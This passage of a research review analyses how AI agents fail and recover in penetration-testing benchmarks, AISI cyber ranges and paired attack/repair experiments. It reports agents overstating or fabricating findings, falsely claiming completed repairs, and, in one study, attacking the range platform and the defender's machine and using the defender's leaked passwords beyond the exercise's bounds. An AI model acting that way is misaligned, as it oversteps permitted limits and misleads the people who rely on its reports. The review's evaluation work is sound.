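Effective progress is not a recovery rate, because an agent can reach a milestone without having made an error. The auditors also looked for causes of failure only in the failed runs, so nobody knows how many of the 69 successful runs contained an error. Still, agents reached the goal in at most 19% of the runs with an error. All 291 failed runs contained at least one error, so if every successful run did too, the share is 69 of 360. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the figure was 27%, but the models and tasks were different.

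Most failed runs got stuck in the middle of the attack. In 39.2% of them, the main obstacle was identifying which part of the target was vulnerable, and in 35.1% it was triggering the vulnerability. Only 3.8% failed mainly when extracting or verifying the result.

### Repetition and drift

Two of the researchers labelled each failed run with every cause of failure they saw in it, from a list of nine. In 66.7% of the failed runs, the agent repeated a mistake that feedback earlier in the run had exposed. In 56.0%, it drifted from the path to the goal onto irrelevant or unpromising ones. In 49.8%, it misjudged whether it had succeeded. The most common cause, found in 80.8%, was that the agent broadly understood the vulnerability but could not work out a valid way to exploit it.

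The misjudgment label covers more than false claims of success at the end of a run. It applies to 145 failed runs, but the systems claimed success only 132 times, including their real successes. Some agents must therefore have misjudged an intermediate step and carried on, much as agents in tool-use tests continue after a silent failure.

These percentages depend on human judgment, so it matters how well the two annotators agreed. They would sometimes agree by chance. If each gave a label to two-thirds of the runs at random, they would agree on 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 56%, of the runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

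kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, agreeing on 88% of the runs would give a value of (0.88 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.73.

On a first sample of 60 failed runs, agreement between the two annotators (kappa) averaged 0.71 over the nine labels. It was 0.83 for drift, 0.70 for repeated mistakes and 0.64 for misjudged success. The researchers calculated these figures after converting both annotators' original labels to an agreed list, which may have hidden some disagreements. On the full set, the average was 0.65, and a third expert helped settle the disputed cases. This agreement is high enough to trust the finding that repetition was common, but too low to read much into a difference of a few points between labels.

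Repetition was also common in all three systems, whereas the other two problems were concentrated in EnIGMA:

| System and model | Repeated a mistake | Drifted from the path | Misjudged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, GPT-4.1 | 51.8% | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| PentestGPT, GPT-5.1 | 82.2% | 51.1% | 6.7% |
| PentestAgent, GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 33.3% | 48.1% |
| PentestAgent, GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
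| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 91.5% | 80.9% |
| EnIGMA, GPT-5.1 | 64.6% | 87.5% | 89.6% |

EnIGMA produced a third of the failed runs but more than half of those with drift or misjudged success. Without it, the rate of drift falls from 56% to 40% and that of misjudged success from 50% to 33%, while repetition falls only from 67% to 63%. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on which systems the researchers chose.

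Yu and colleagues describe drift and repetition as strongly coupled, because 74.8% of the runs that drifted also contained a repeated mistake. But about 56% of the runs that did not drift also contained one, so repetition was common even without drift.

Less repetition also did not always go with more success. With the stronger model, PentestAgent and PentestGPT both solved more runs, but PentestAgent's failed runs contained much less repetition and PentestGPT's contained much more. EnIGMA repeated mistakes less often but did not solve more runs. Some of this may again be because the stronger model failed only on the harder tasks.

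*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repetition distinguishes failure from success by measuring it in both failed and successful runs, using nine models on reverse-engineering CTF challenges. On the harder of its two challenge sets, failed runs repeated commands more than successful ones for every model. The paper reports the difference as Cliff's delta, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run repeats commands more than a randomly chosen failed one, minus the chance that it repeats them less. The values ranged from −0.36 to −0.48, a clear but far from complete separation.

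Failed runs also lasted much longer, with a median of 12.2 minutes against 1.9 for successful ones, so agents had more time to repeat themselves. They may have repeated themselves largely because they had not understood the program and could do little except look at it again. On the harder set, the agent recognised the main method the program used to transform its data in 76% of successful runs, compared with 46% of failed runs. When Benkraouda and colleagues raised the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge, only 10 to 14% of the failures they retested became successes, which also suggests that most of these agents lacked understanding more than time.

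An earlier study, *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025), found similar loops when it tested six older systems, including GPT-4, Claude and PentestGPT, on practice machines. Agents repeated commands they had already completed, or retried parts of a task as if they did not know how the first attempt had ended. The researchers attributed 68% of this looping to instructions with no stopping condition, 22% to information not being shared between components, and 10% to a tendency to repeat safe steps. These percentages don't measure how often agents looped. The last cause is also hard to establish from a trace, which records a model's actions but not the reasons for them.

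In the same tests, the agent kept issuing malformed commands even after it received corrective feedback. Current models handle such errors much better in coding tests, so this finding may be out of date.

### A repair harness turned to attack

EnIGMA has the most direct link to program repair of any system in the audit. Its developers built it on SWE-agent, the harness for SWE-bench tasks, according to Benkraouda and colleagues, and added interactive tools for debugging and communicating with a remote target. It therefore gives some indication of how an approach designed for program repair works in offensive tasks.

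With GPT-4.1, EnIGMA solved 21.7% of its runs, against 10.0% for PentestAgent and 6.7% for PentestGPT. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to EnIGMA's tools, which make it easier for a model to turn a planned action into a working command. But EnIGMA's failed runs reached only 29% of the milestones on average, compared with around 40% for the other systems. About nine in ten of EnIGMA's failed runs drifted.

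Yu and colleagues suggest that once EnIGMA has settled on the wrong part of the target, its repair loop "may keep refining an unproductive branch". One EnIGMA run with GPT-4.1 shows a simple version of this. When the agent tried to edit a script, the harness returned a message that the change had not been applied, with a warning not to run the same edit again. The agent repeated the edit later in the run. SWE-agent's developers had seen the same behaviour in software repair and called it "Failed Edit Recovery".

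The suggestion is plausible because fixing local errors can keep an agent from changing its plan. Suppose an agent writes a script aimed at the wrong part of a system. The script crashes, and the agent fixes it. The script then stops at a missing library, and the agent replaces the library. Each successful fix gives the agent a reason to continue, although no version of the script could work. The agent's recovery rate would be high if measured per error and zero if measured per run. In a repair task, the code is certain to contain the fault, so the same persistence is more likely to succeed.

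If this is what happened, a good repair score could even be misleading. But the audit cannot establish that it did, partly because "drift" is ambiguous. The label covers agents that lose focus on the right path and spend effort elsewhere, which can mean either refining a bad approach for too long or abandoning a good one too soon. In one of the auditors' examples, EnIGMA met repeated timeouts, started checking its connection and never returned to the main task, so it arguably changed its plan too readily.

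With the same two models, the other two systems drifted in 22 to 51% of failed runs, so the models alone cannot explain EnIGMA's rate of about 90%. EnIGMA differs from those systems in its instructions, tools and memory, as well as in its descent from repair software. Its developers also designed it for challenges that end with a flag, which might explain why it so often misjudged success on tasks that do not. The audit includes no version of EnIGMA without the repair loop and no other system descended from repair software. EnIGMA's results also varied more between repetitions of the whole benchmark than those of the other two systems.

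The question of prediction mostly concerns models that are good at repair, rather than harnesses built for it. Benkraouda and colleagues' tests give one hint about models, because they ran all nine in the same harness. One was a version of GPT-5.3 specialised for code, which they call Codex. With the standard prompt, Codex solved the smallest share of challenges, 44.7%, but reached the largest share of intermediate stages, 62.1%. Benkraouda and colleagues concluded from a sample of its traces that it wrote working scripts and used its tools well, but often failed to combine the results into a flag.

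Codex also gave up in 98% of its failures instead of endlessly refining an approach, while the other models mostly ran out of budget or turns. The best model solved 62.4% of the challenges. Each model attempted each challenge only once, so Codex's last place could be partly bad luck. Still, its results show that a model can be good at the coding parts of an attack without being good at finishing one.

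### Short tasks and long ones

Each of the auditors' tasks involved one named vulnerability on one target. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes longer attacks. Its 200 failed traces, 40 from each of five systems, come from short web challenges, complete practice machines and a network of five machines. Two researchers assigned each failure to a single category and resolved disagreements by discussion.

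| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| Committed to one path too early | 16% |
| Explored too much or too little before acting | 12% |
| Failed to link the steps of an attack | 12% |

In the first two categories, which make up 42% of the failures, the agent typically had the right idea but could not carry it out. In the other 58%, it had the necessary tools and knowledge but lost track of its findings or chose a poor path. Yu and colleagues' figures look much higher, with one category, drift, in 56% of failed runs, but they allowed several labels per run. An agent that committed too early, then forgot a finding and mistyped a command would get three labels from them and one from Deng and colleagues.

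The main cause of failure changed with the length of the task. On the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, problems with tools and knowledge caused 68% of the failures. On the five-machine network, where an attack needs five to ten steps, problems with planning and memory caused 79%. Deng and colleagues use this division to argue for their own agent, so they had an interest in a sharp contrast. But the shift is to be expected, because an agent on a short task has little to remember and few paths to choose between.

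If repair scores predict recovery at all, they should do so better for short attacks than for long ones. Incorrect commands and misread output resemble the errors in self-debugging experiments, so a model that does well in those experiments should have an advantage on short attacks. Forgetting a much earlier finding or staying too long on one path is less similar to the errors in a repair benchmark, where most tasks need only a few changed lines.

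Changing the model had uneven effects here too. All five systems did better on the web challenges with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. On 13 practice machines, four of the systems improved, while the fifth, Cochise, which specialises in attacks on company networks, took full control of four machines with either model.

### Newer agents on old practice machines

These audits mostly describe agents from 2025 or early 2026. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compares two generations of PentestGPT on three public practice machines. The older version used the open model Kimi K2.5, and a person carried out the commands. The newer version was redesigned to run by itself and used Claude Opus 4.8.

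The older set-up solved the easiest machine in all five trials but stalled on the other two, where it completed seven to nine of the 14 subtasks. The newer one succeeded in all 17 trials that the researchers included. In eight of those, it had an additional store of notes, which made no difference to the outcome.

In the three stalled runs, the agent kept varying a failed tactic without changing its broader approach, which the researchers call fixation. One agent did this for about six rounds and another for about ten. The third also repeated analysis it had already done. In each case, the trace already contained findings that the agent could have used to make progress. Yu and colleagues' audit found similar repetition in a system with a different model.

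In at least one of its successes, the newer agent clearly recovered by changing its plan. On one machine, it tried a route to full control, established that the route did not work, and succeeded by another. The stalled agents failed to make this kind of recovery. The newer agent's three trials on that machine without the extra notes cost between $1.84 and $10.28, so some runs were evidently much less direct than others.

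The perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers excluded trials that ended because of a crash, a refusal by the model's provider, or a limit that cut off an agent still making progress. These exclusions are reasonable for studying how an agent reasons, but an attacker would count such runs as failures. All three machines also have public walkthroughs, which the models may have seen in training. The two set-ups differ in model, harness and memory, so the comparison cannot show which difference ended the stalling.

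The researchers then made three exploratory runs on a longer practice machine, this time with Claude Opus 5. All three used up their 60 decisions without taking control of the machine. In each run, the agent did little except examine and test the same two parts of the target, and two of the three records contain no attempt to exploit anything. Yet the agent never repeated a task with the same objective. It kept dividing the problem into smaller questions, and it returned to something it had already examined only after finding new evidence.

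The three runs show that an agent can stop repeating its mistakes and still not recover. An auditor who counted only repeated actions would have found nothing wrong with them. Three runs are too few to show that long targets defeat current agents, and newer models have completed AISI's hardest range.

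## Tests of whole operations: CyScenarioBench and the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

CyScenarioBench and the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges test an agent on a whole operation, so their scores should reflect recovery from errors more than scores on single targets do. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists AISI's other reasons for moving beyond CTF challenges: they lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

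### CyScenarioBench

Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents, which it breaks down into attack trees. An attack tree maps the ways to reach a goal and the conditions each step depends on. For example, someone who wants to read a file in a locked office could borrow a key or wait until a colleague is inside.

The benchmark has three levels. At the task level, the model does one thing, such as writing code, and never has to adapt. At the path level, it follows one branch of the tree through several steps, which tests longer-term planning and decisions. At the campaign level, it faces a complete attack with several possible routes and uncertain information. Irregular lists adaptation and recovery among the abilities that only this level measures. That makes sense, because a model confined to one branch can correct a failed step but has little room to change its plan.

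Irregular also records how models fail, including by losing track of the context, choosing the wrong branch, planning into a dead end and troubleshooting inadequately. It counts how often a model assumes a change in the system that could not have happened. These are the right things to record for a study of recovery, but Irregular says its measurement of how errors accumulate and how well a model tracks the system's state "remains coarse-grained" and may miss subtle decline.

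The published results are success rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the scenarios and on a separate suite of single tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
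| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra more than doubled Sol's score on the scenarios but scored at most 15 points higher on the single tasks. Sol was already close to the maximum on two of the three kinds of single task, which left Astra little room to improve there. The difference in gains is therefore not enough to conclude that Astra mainly got better at adapting.

Small improvements on each step also add up over a long scenario. Suppose a scenario has n steps, the agent makes an error on each step with probability p, and it corrects a share r of its errors. If any uncorrected error ends the run, then

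success = (1 − p × (1 − r))ⁿ

On a ten-step task, an agent that makes an error on 12.3% of steps and never corrects one succeeds 27% of the time, the same rate as Sol. A successor could reach Astra's 59% either by cutting its error rate to 5.1% without correcting any errors, or by making as many errors as before and correcting 58% of them. The scenario score is the same in both cases, although only the second agent has learned to recover.

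Another of Irregular's results suggests that large gains are not specific to long scenarios. The FrontierCyber suite gives the model a security objective on real software or hardware with no planted weakness. Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy and Sol solved 14%, a larger gain than on CyScenarioBench.

Astra also solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. If the scenarios count equally, it averaged about a 66% success rate on those nine, so it failed roughly a third of the time on scenarios it could solve. Those failures would be the most useful runs for studying recovery, because the same model succeeded on the same scenario in another run. The success rates don't show what differed between the failed and successful runs.

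### The Last Ones

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network to which the agent already has access. AISI reported in April 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

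With ten attempts each, luck alone could explain the difference between three and six. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control systems range that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

The early version's three successful runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 of the attack's 32 steps, or more than half. The step count doesn't show how many errors the agent overcame before failing, or whether it failed because of a fault it could not diagnose, a bad plan or an exhausted budget.

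Failing a range also doesn't necessarily show which skill an agent lacked. AISI found that the early version got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure to complete the range does not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Success on single tasks did not guarantee success on the ranges. AISI has a separate suite of narrow cyber tasks, six of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, but even its later version failed The Last Ones in 4 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six in every attempt, but solved The Last Ones in only 3 of 10. A program repair score probably predicts performance on an undefended network even less reliably than these near-perfect scores did, because repair is less like an attack than the narrow cyber tasks are.

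### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI had planted a weak route for the agent to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy and gave the agents only an objective.

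GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

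The conditions favoured the agents. AISI disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results do not describe those versions. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the machines ran automated protection software, but no human or AI responded to incidents.

A configuration mistake also gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began as intruders with a foothold in the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version. The mistake matters for studying recovery because it let the agents skip a stage at which they might have failed, and it probably also gave them more systems to turn to when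 an attempt failed.

The agents had no internet access, which made the range harder because they could not look up a solution. The network was also less typical because it had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways to break in but also less to search.

### Whether finishing a range demonstrates recovery

One could argue that counting recoveries is unnecessary when an agent completes a range as long as Zero Energy, because it has probably recovered from errors along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed many hours to reach the objective (the median was 15.4), and an agent is unlikely to work that long without a failed command or a wrong guess. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Zorz, says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built "or repaired their own tools", and a tool that needs repair has usually failed.

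This argument is convincing for the two Astra models. An agent could get a perfect score on short CTF challenges simply by making no errors, but it could not plausibly complete a 15-hour run that way. Twelve runs are a small sample, but a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of solving all 12.

A low score does not imply that an agent recovers poorly from individual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, so its recovery rate by run was also zero, but it may have recovered from many errors before one stopped it, or it may have run out of time or tokens. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more of either, or with different prompting. An evaluator could not tell from the score whether Sol was one missing skill away from success or nowhere near it.

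Even a perfect success rate doesn't show how an agent recovered from errors. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both score 100%, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The newer model may have made fewer errors, noticed them sooner, chosen better remedies or simply worked faster. The success rate also doesn't show whether the agents mostly fixed failed steps or changed their plans. This distinction matters when comparing these results with repair benchmarks, because repair tasks exercise local correction much more than changes of plan.

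Finally, an agent that finishes a range has recovered only from errors that were survivable in that range. On an undefended network, most errors probably are survivable.

### Time and tokens

As on Cybench, the score depends partly on the evaluator's budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy used a median of 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at that point, the score would have been 6 out of 12 instead of 12 out of 12, assuming the agent behaved the same way. A 24-hour limit would have stopped at least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs. Either limit would have made the score much lower without changing the model's ability to recover from errors.

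AISI has seen this effect in its other tests. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. On the narrow tasks, AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 failed to solve only one long task reliably under this cap, and it solved that task in every attempt without the cap. AISI notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. The measured gap between an older and a newer model therefore also depends on the budget, and comparing that gap with the models' repair scores could give a different result at another limit.

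Budgets also affect how much recovery matters to an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and its fastest cost about $50. At those prices, an attacker whose agent gets stuck can afford to start again many times, if the target hasn't changed and nobody has noticed the first attempt.

### Mistakes that a defender would notice

On The Last Ones and Zero Energy, an agent can set off alerts and still try other approaches until its budget runs out.

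A range without defenders gives the same score to an agent that makes few errors and one that makes many, as long as both recover from all of them. Suppose one agent makes 30 errors per run and another makes 5, and both always recover. Both score 100% on an undefended range. If each error had an independent 5% chance of alerting a defender who shuts the agent out for good, the first agent would succeed in 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of its runs, and the second in 0.95⁵, or 77%. Against such a defender, avoiding errors matters more than recovering from them. The independent 5% chance is invented for illustration, since some errors are silent and others set off every alarm.

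CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that react to the agent, but Irregular doesn't report how much they affected the scores. A higher scenario score may not mean that an agent is better at avoiding detection. Astra's scenario score was more than twice Sol's, but its success at avoiding detection on the single tasks was practically the same.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on responding defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack several simulated networks, first undefended and then with AI agents defending them. The defenders used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the lead authors' company. The researchers counted the flags captured within an hour on two test networks, and the machines the attacker fully controlled on two commercial ranges normally used for training exercises.

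| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network, one machine defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Small test network, all machines defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Large test network, one machine defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| Large test network, all machines defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
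| Company range | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Military range | all 15 machines, over about 48 hours | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

According to the paper's abstract, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55%, but some defended runs in its tables fall outside that range. With a single machine defended, the attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags. On the company range with alias2-mini defending, it took control of 85% of the machines, the same as with no defender.

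The zeros on the test networks are poor evidence about the attacker's ability to recover, because the defenders mostly won by closing off the machines before the attacker got anywhere. On the large network, this made every server unreachable, presumably to legitimate users too, so the attacker had no working route left to try. When one machine was defended on the small network, the attacker changed its plan and used an equivalent machine that nobody was defending.

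The company range is more informative because the target changed while the attacker was working. The defender, the current-generation model Opus 4.6, slowed the attacker by replacing passwords and blocking connections. The attacker eventually found a gap in the defences and took control of the network, but it needed 12 hours and 9 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 11 minutes in the best undefended session. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also point to the drop from 11 machines to 6, but this is weaker evidence because the attacker also ended with 6 machines in another undefended session, where some had crashed.

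On the military range, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker tried other approaches for about six more hours, but none worked. An undefended range would not have exposed this failure to recover. The comparison with the undefended attack is uneven, though, because that attack had much more time. It took about 48 hours over several sessions, and the attacker compromised only three machines in the first, which lasted just over four hours. The defended sessions lasted 6 hours and 53 minutes and 4 hours and 39 minutes.

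The second of those sessions also raises doubts about how much the defender contributed. The alias2-mini defender put its blocking rules in the wrong place, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. The attacker failed mainly because of protections the network already had. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that results vary from run to run and need statistical evaluation, which isn't possible with so few sessions.

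They also think their tests make detection look easier than it would be in practice, because the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be discreet. An agent can understand that mistakes have serious consequences and still make them in a way that alerts a defender, and neither an undefended range nor a repair benchmark would penalize it for doing so.

The study is also weak evidence against inferring one ability from another. Alias2-mini captured none of 164 flags when attacking the test networks, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. Yet it defended about as well as Opus 4.6 on the two networks with both conditions. Securing a machine and repairing a program are different tasks, but both consist of removing weaknesses, and here a model could do that well without being able to exploit them. Attack and defense were not equally hard, though, because the defenders knew the networks and had full access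 to them.

### What goes wrong in long runs

Long operations bring failures that shorter tests rarely produce. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, when sessions passed eight hours, the record of the attacking agent's work approached the maximum length the model could read. The harness then replaced older parts of the record with a summary, which left out login details and earlier findings. The agent re-examined machines and retried approaches it had already completed.

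This looks like the repetition that Yu and colleagues found in shorter runs, but the cause is different. The agent may have understood its earlier error and then lost the record of it. Better diagnosis of each fault would not help with this, so even a model that is excellent at self-debugging could fail to recover late in an operation. Saving findings outside the conversation reduced the loss in these tests but did not eliminate it.

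Besides the harness, a human operator also influenced these runs. The agent sometimes paused for instructions, and the operator replied only "continue". This reply gave no hints, but an agent that stops until someone prompts it has not recovered by itself, so counting such a run as fully autonomous would overstate its abilities. A real attacker could, however, send the same message.

Some agents also went outside the exercise when they changed plans. When the defences blocked their intended targets, agents began to attack the platform running the range and the defender's machine. In another case, an agent found the defender's instructions in a shared file and used the passwords in them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to separate the two agents and rule the infrastructure out of bounds. Like flags that agents find in published solutions, these actions could be counted as successful recoveries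 in a final score.

### False success in a real campaign

Agents have also carried out attacks outside test environments. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* summarises the case as one in which a model ran most of the intrusion from end to end.

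The model was Anthropic's own Claude. According to Anthropic's report, it often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to verify its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This is the same problem that auditors found in nearly half of the claimed successes in simulated penetration tests. Human operators in the campaign could catch such errors, so it shows that a model can be useful in a real attack without reliably noticing its own failures. The campaign also used a 2025 model, while the perfect scores on Zero Energy suggest that the newest models either make fewer such claims or catch them in time, at least when they can keep testing the same network for hours without anyone responding.

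## The same flaw attacked and repaired: paired experiments

A model may score higher on SWE-bench than on a cyber range because it is better at repairing than attacking, or because the range has harder problems. In paired experiments, researchers have an agent exploit a flaw in a program and separately have the same kind of agent repair it. Using the same flaw for both tasks largely rules out the second explanation.

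Even on the same flaw, attack and repair are not equally demanding. An exploit only has to work once, on the existing program. A patch has to stop the exploit, ideally in all its variations, without breaking anything else. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) calls offensive success "self-certifying" because a captured flag or a working exploit is its own proof. A patch that blocks the known exploit may leave others open or disable the whole feature. A ten-point gap between a model's attack and repair scores therefore doesn't mean the model is ten points better at attacking. Comparing models is safer, because they all face the same two checks.

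### 209 known flaws

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested three systems on 209 publicly disclosed flaws in how programs handle memory. An attack passed if it reproduced the observable signs of the flaw, and a repair passed if the patched program built and those signs disappeared. The agent received the same crash report for both tasks.

| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack |
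|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) | +6.7 points |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were clearly better at attacking these flaws than at repairing them. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it exploited, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the three models, GPT-5.5 came first in both roles. Opus 4.7 exploited six more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired 55 fewer. The type of flaw also mattered. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, but repaired only 11 of them.

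These totals don't show whether a system repaired the same flaws it could attack, but we can estimate this from the confidence intervals that Heldt and colleagues report. The width of those intervals depends on how many flaws a system could attack but not repair, or repair but not attack. By this estimate, Opus 4.7 repaired about 98 of the 167 flaws it could attack (59%) and 22 of the 42 it could not (52%). GPT-5.3-Codex repaired about 140 of 161 (87%) and 35 of 48 (73%). GPT-5.5 failed to attack only eight flaws, too few for a comparison. We reconstructed these counts from rounded figures, but they suggest that a successful attack on a flaw was only a weak sign that the same system could repair it.

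Agents may have remembered some of the published exploits and fixes. The repair check was also lenient, because it did not require the rest of the program to keep working. A stricter check would probably have widened the gap for the two systems that were better at attacking than at repairing.

### Seven systems on private flaws

To limit the effect of memory, Heldt and colleagues also tested agents in five software environments with no published solutions. Some of the flaws were real ones that the researchers had privately reported and nobody had fixed yet. Scores ran from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and a repair had to preserve the program's functions. Agents scored higher on repair in two environments (0.500 to 0.333 and 0.379 to 0.324) and higher on attack in three (0.190 to 0, 0.333 to 0 and 0.603 to 0.083). In two separate environments built around cryptographic weaknesses, repair scores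 were higher by 0.596 and 0.204. Whether agents seem better at attack or repair therefore depends heavily on which flaws the researchers choose.

Seven systems attempted both attack and repair in the five private environments, so we can check whether the better repairers were also the better attackers. The ranks below are calculated from the published scores, and tied systems each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

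| System | Attack score | Attack rank | Repair score | Repair rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.217 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.593 | 2 | 0.315 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.533 | 3 | 0.000 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.519 | 4 | 0.130 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 5.5 | 0.233 | 2 |
| Daybreak Blue | 0.133 | 5.5 | 0.200 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.044 | 7 | 0.217 | 3.5 |

The average rank is 4. Let a be a system's attack rank minus 4, and let b be its repair rank minus 4. The rank correlation is then

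correlation = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

For Opus 5, a is −3 and b is −0.5, so it contributes 1.5 to the numerator. GLM-5.3 contributes 6, because it ranks high in both roles, and Qwen3.8 Max contributes −3. Over all seven systems, the numerator is 1.5 and each sum of squares is 27.5, so the correlation is 1.5 / 27.5, or about 0.05. On these tasks, a system's repair rank gave practically no information about its attack rank.

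This correlation is calculated from published figures. Heldt and colleagues do not report it, and it is fragile. It changes to −0.38 without GLM-5.3 and to 0.23 without GPT-5.6 Sol. With seven systems, only a correlation above about 0.79 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this comparison could miss a fairly strong relationship. The repair ranks also rest on only three environments, because no system earned repair credit in the other two. Partial credit adds uncertainty, because a score of 0.2 can mean a few complete repairs or many incomplete ones.

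Safeguards may also have lowered some attack scores. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks near the bottom in attack here, but its Cybench score rose sharply after the testers' account passed a verification check. However, Daybreak Blue, a system accessed through OpenAI's programme for cyber work, got the same attack score as Sol, so refusals may not fully explain Sol's low score.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which combines tests of triggering and patching vulnerabilities, shows how large this problem can be. It counts refusals as failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.3%, but their order is reversed on AISI's hardest range. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in one entry and 74.6% in another marked "CVP". A correlation based on such scores partly measures which requests each company blocks.

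### Repairs that agents wrongly called complete

Heldt and colleagues also compared agents' final reports with their scores in a random sample of runs. In the private environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 of the sampled repair runs with known scores, and nine of those runs earned less than full credit. On the cryptographic tasks, this was true of one in five. In ten of the private repair runs, agents claimed that both their security and functionality checks had passed, and seven of those runs earned less than full credit.

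The sample is tiny and the standard is strict, because a repair that earned most of the credit still counts as a false claim. Language models labelled the reports, and two of the models agreed on 82% of the decisions in a subset. Heldt and colleagues do not treat the false claims as evidence of deliberate deception.

Larger studies of ordinary coding work have found the same habit. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of the 339 claims it studied that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its new routine had discarded every instruction for creating them. The agent found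 the mistake only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

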